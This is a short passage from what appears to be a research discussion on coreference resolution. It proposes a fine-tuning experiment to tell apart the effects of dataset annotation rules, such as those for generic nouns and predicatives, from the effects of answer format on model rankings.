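Researchers could separate the effect of annotation rules from the effect of answer format by fine-tuning every coreference model on examples that teach the format but include only links that both datasets accept. If the rankings then agreed on those links but reversed on generic nouns or on phrases like "a surgeon" in "Ada is a surgeon", the annotation rules would be the most likely cause of the reversal.
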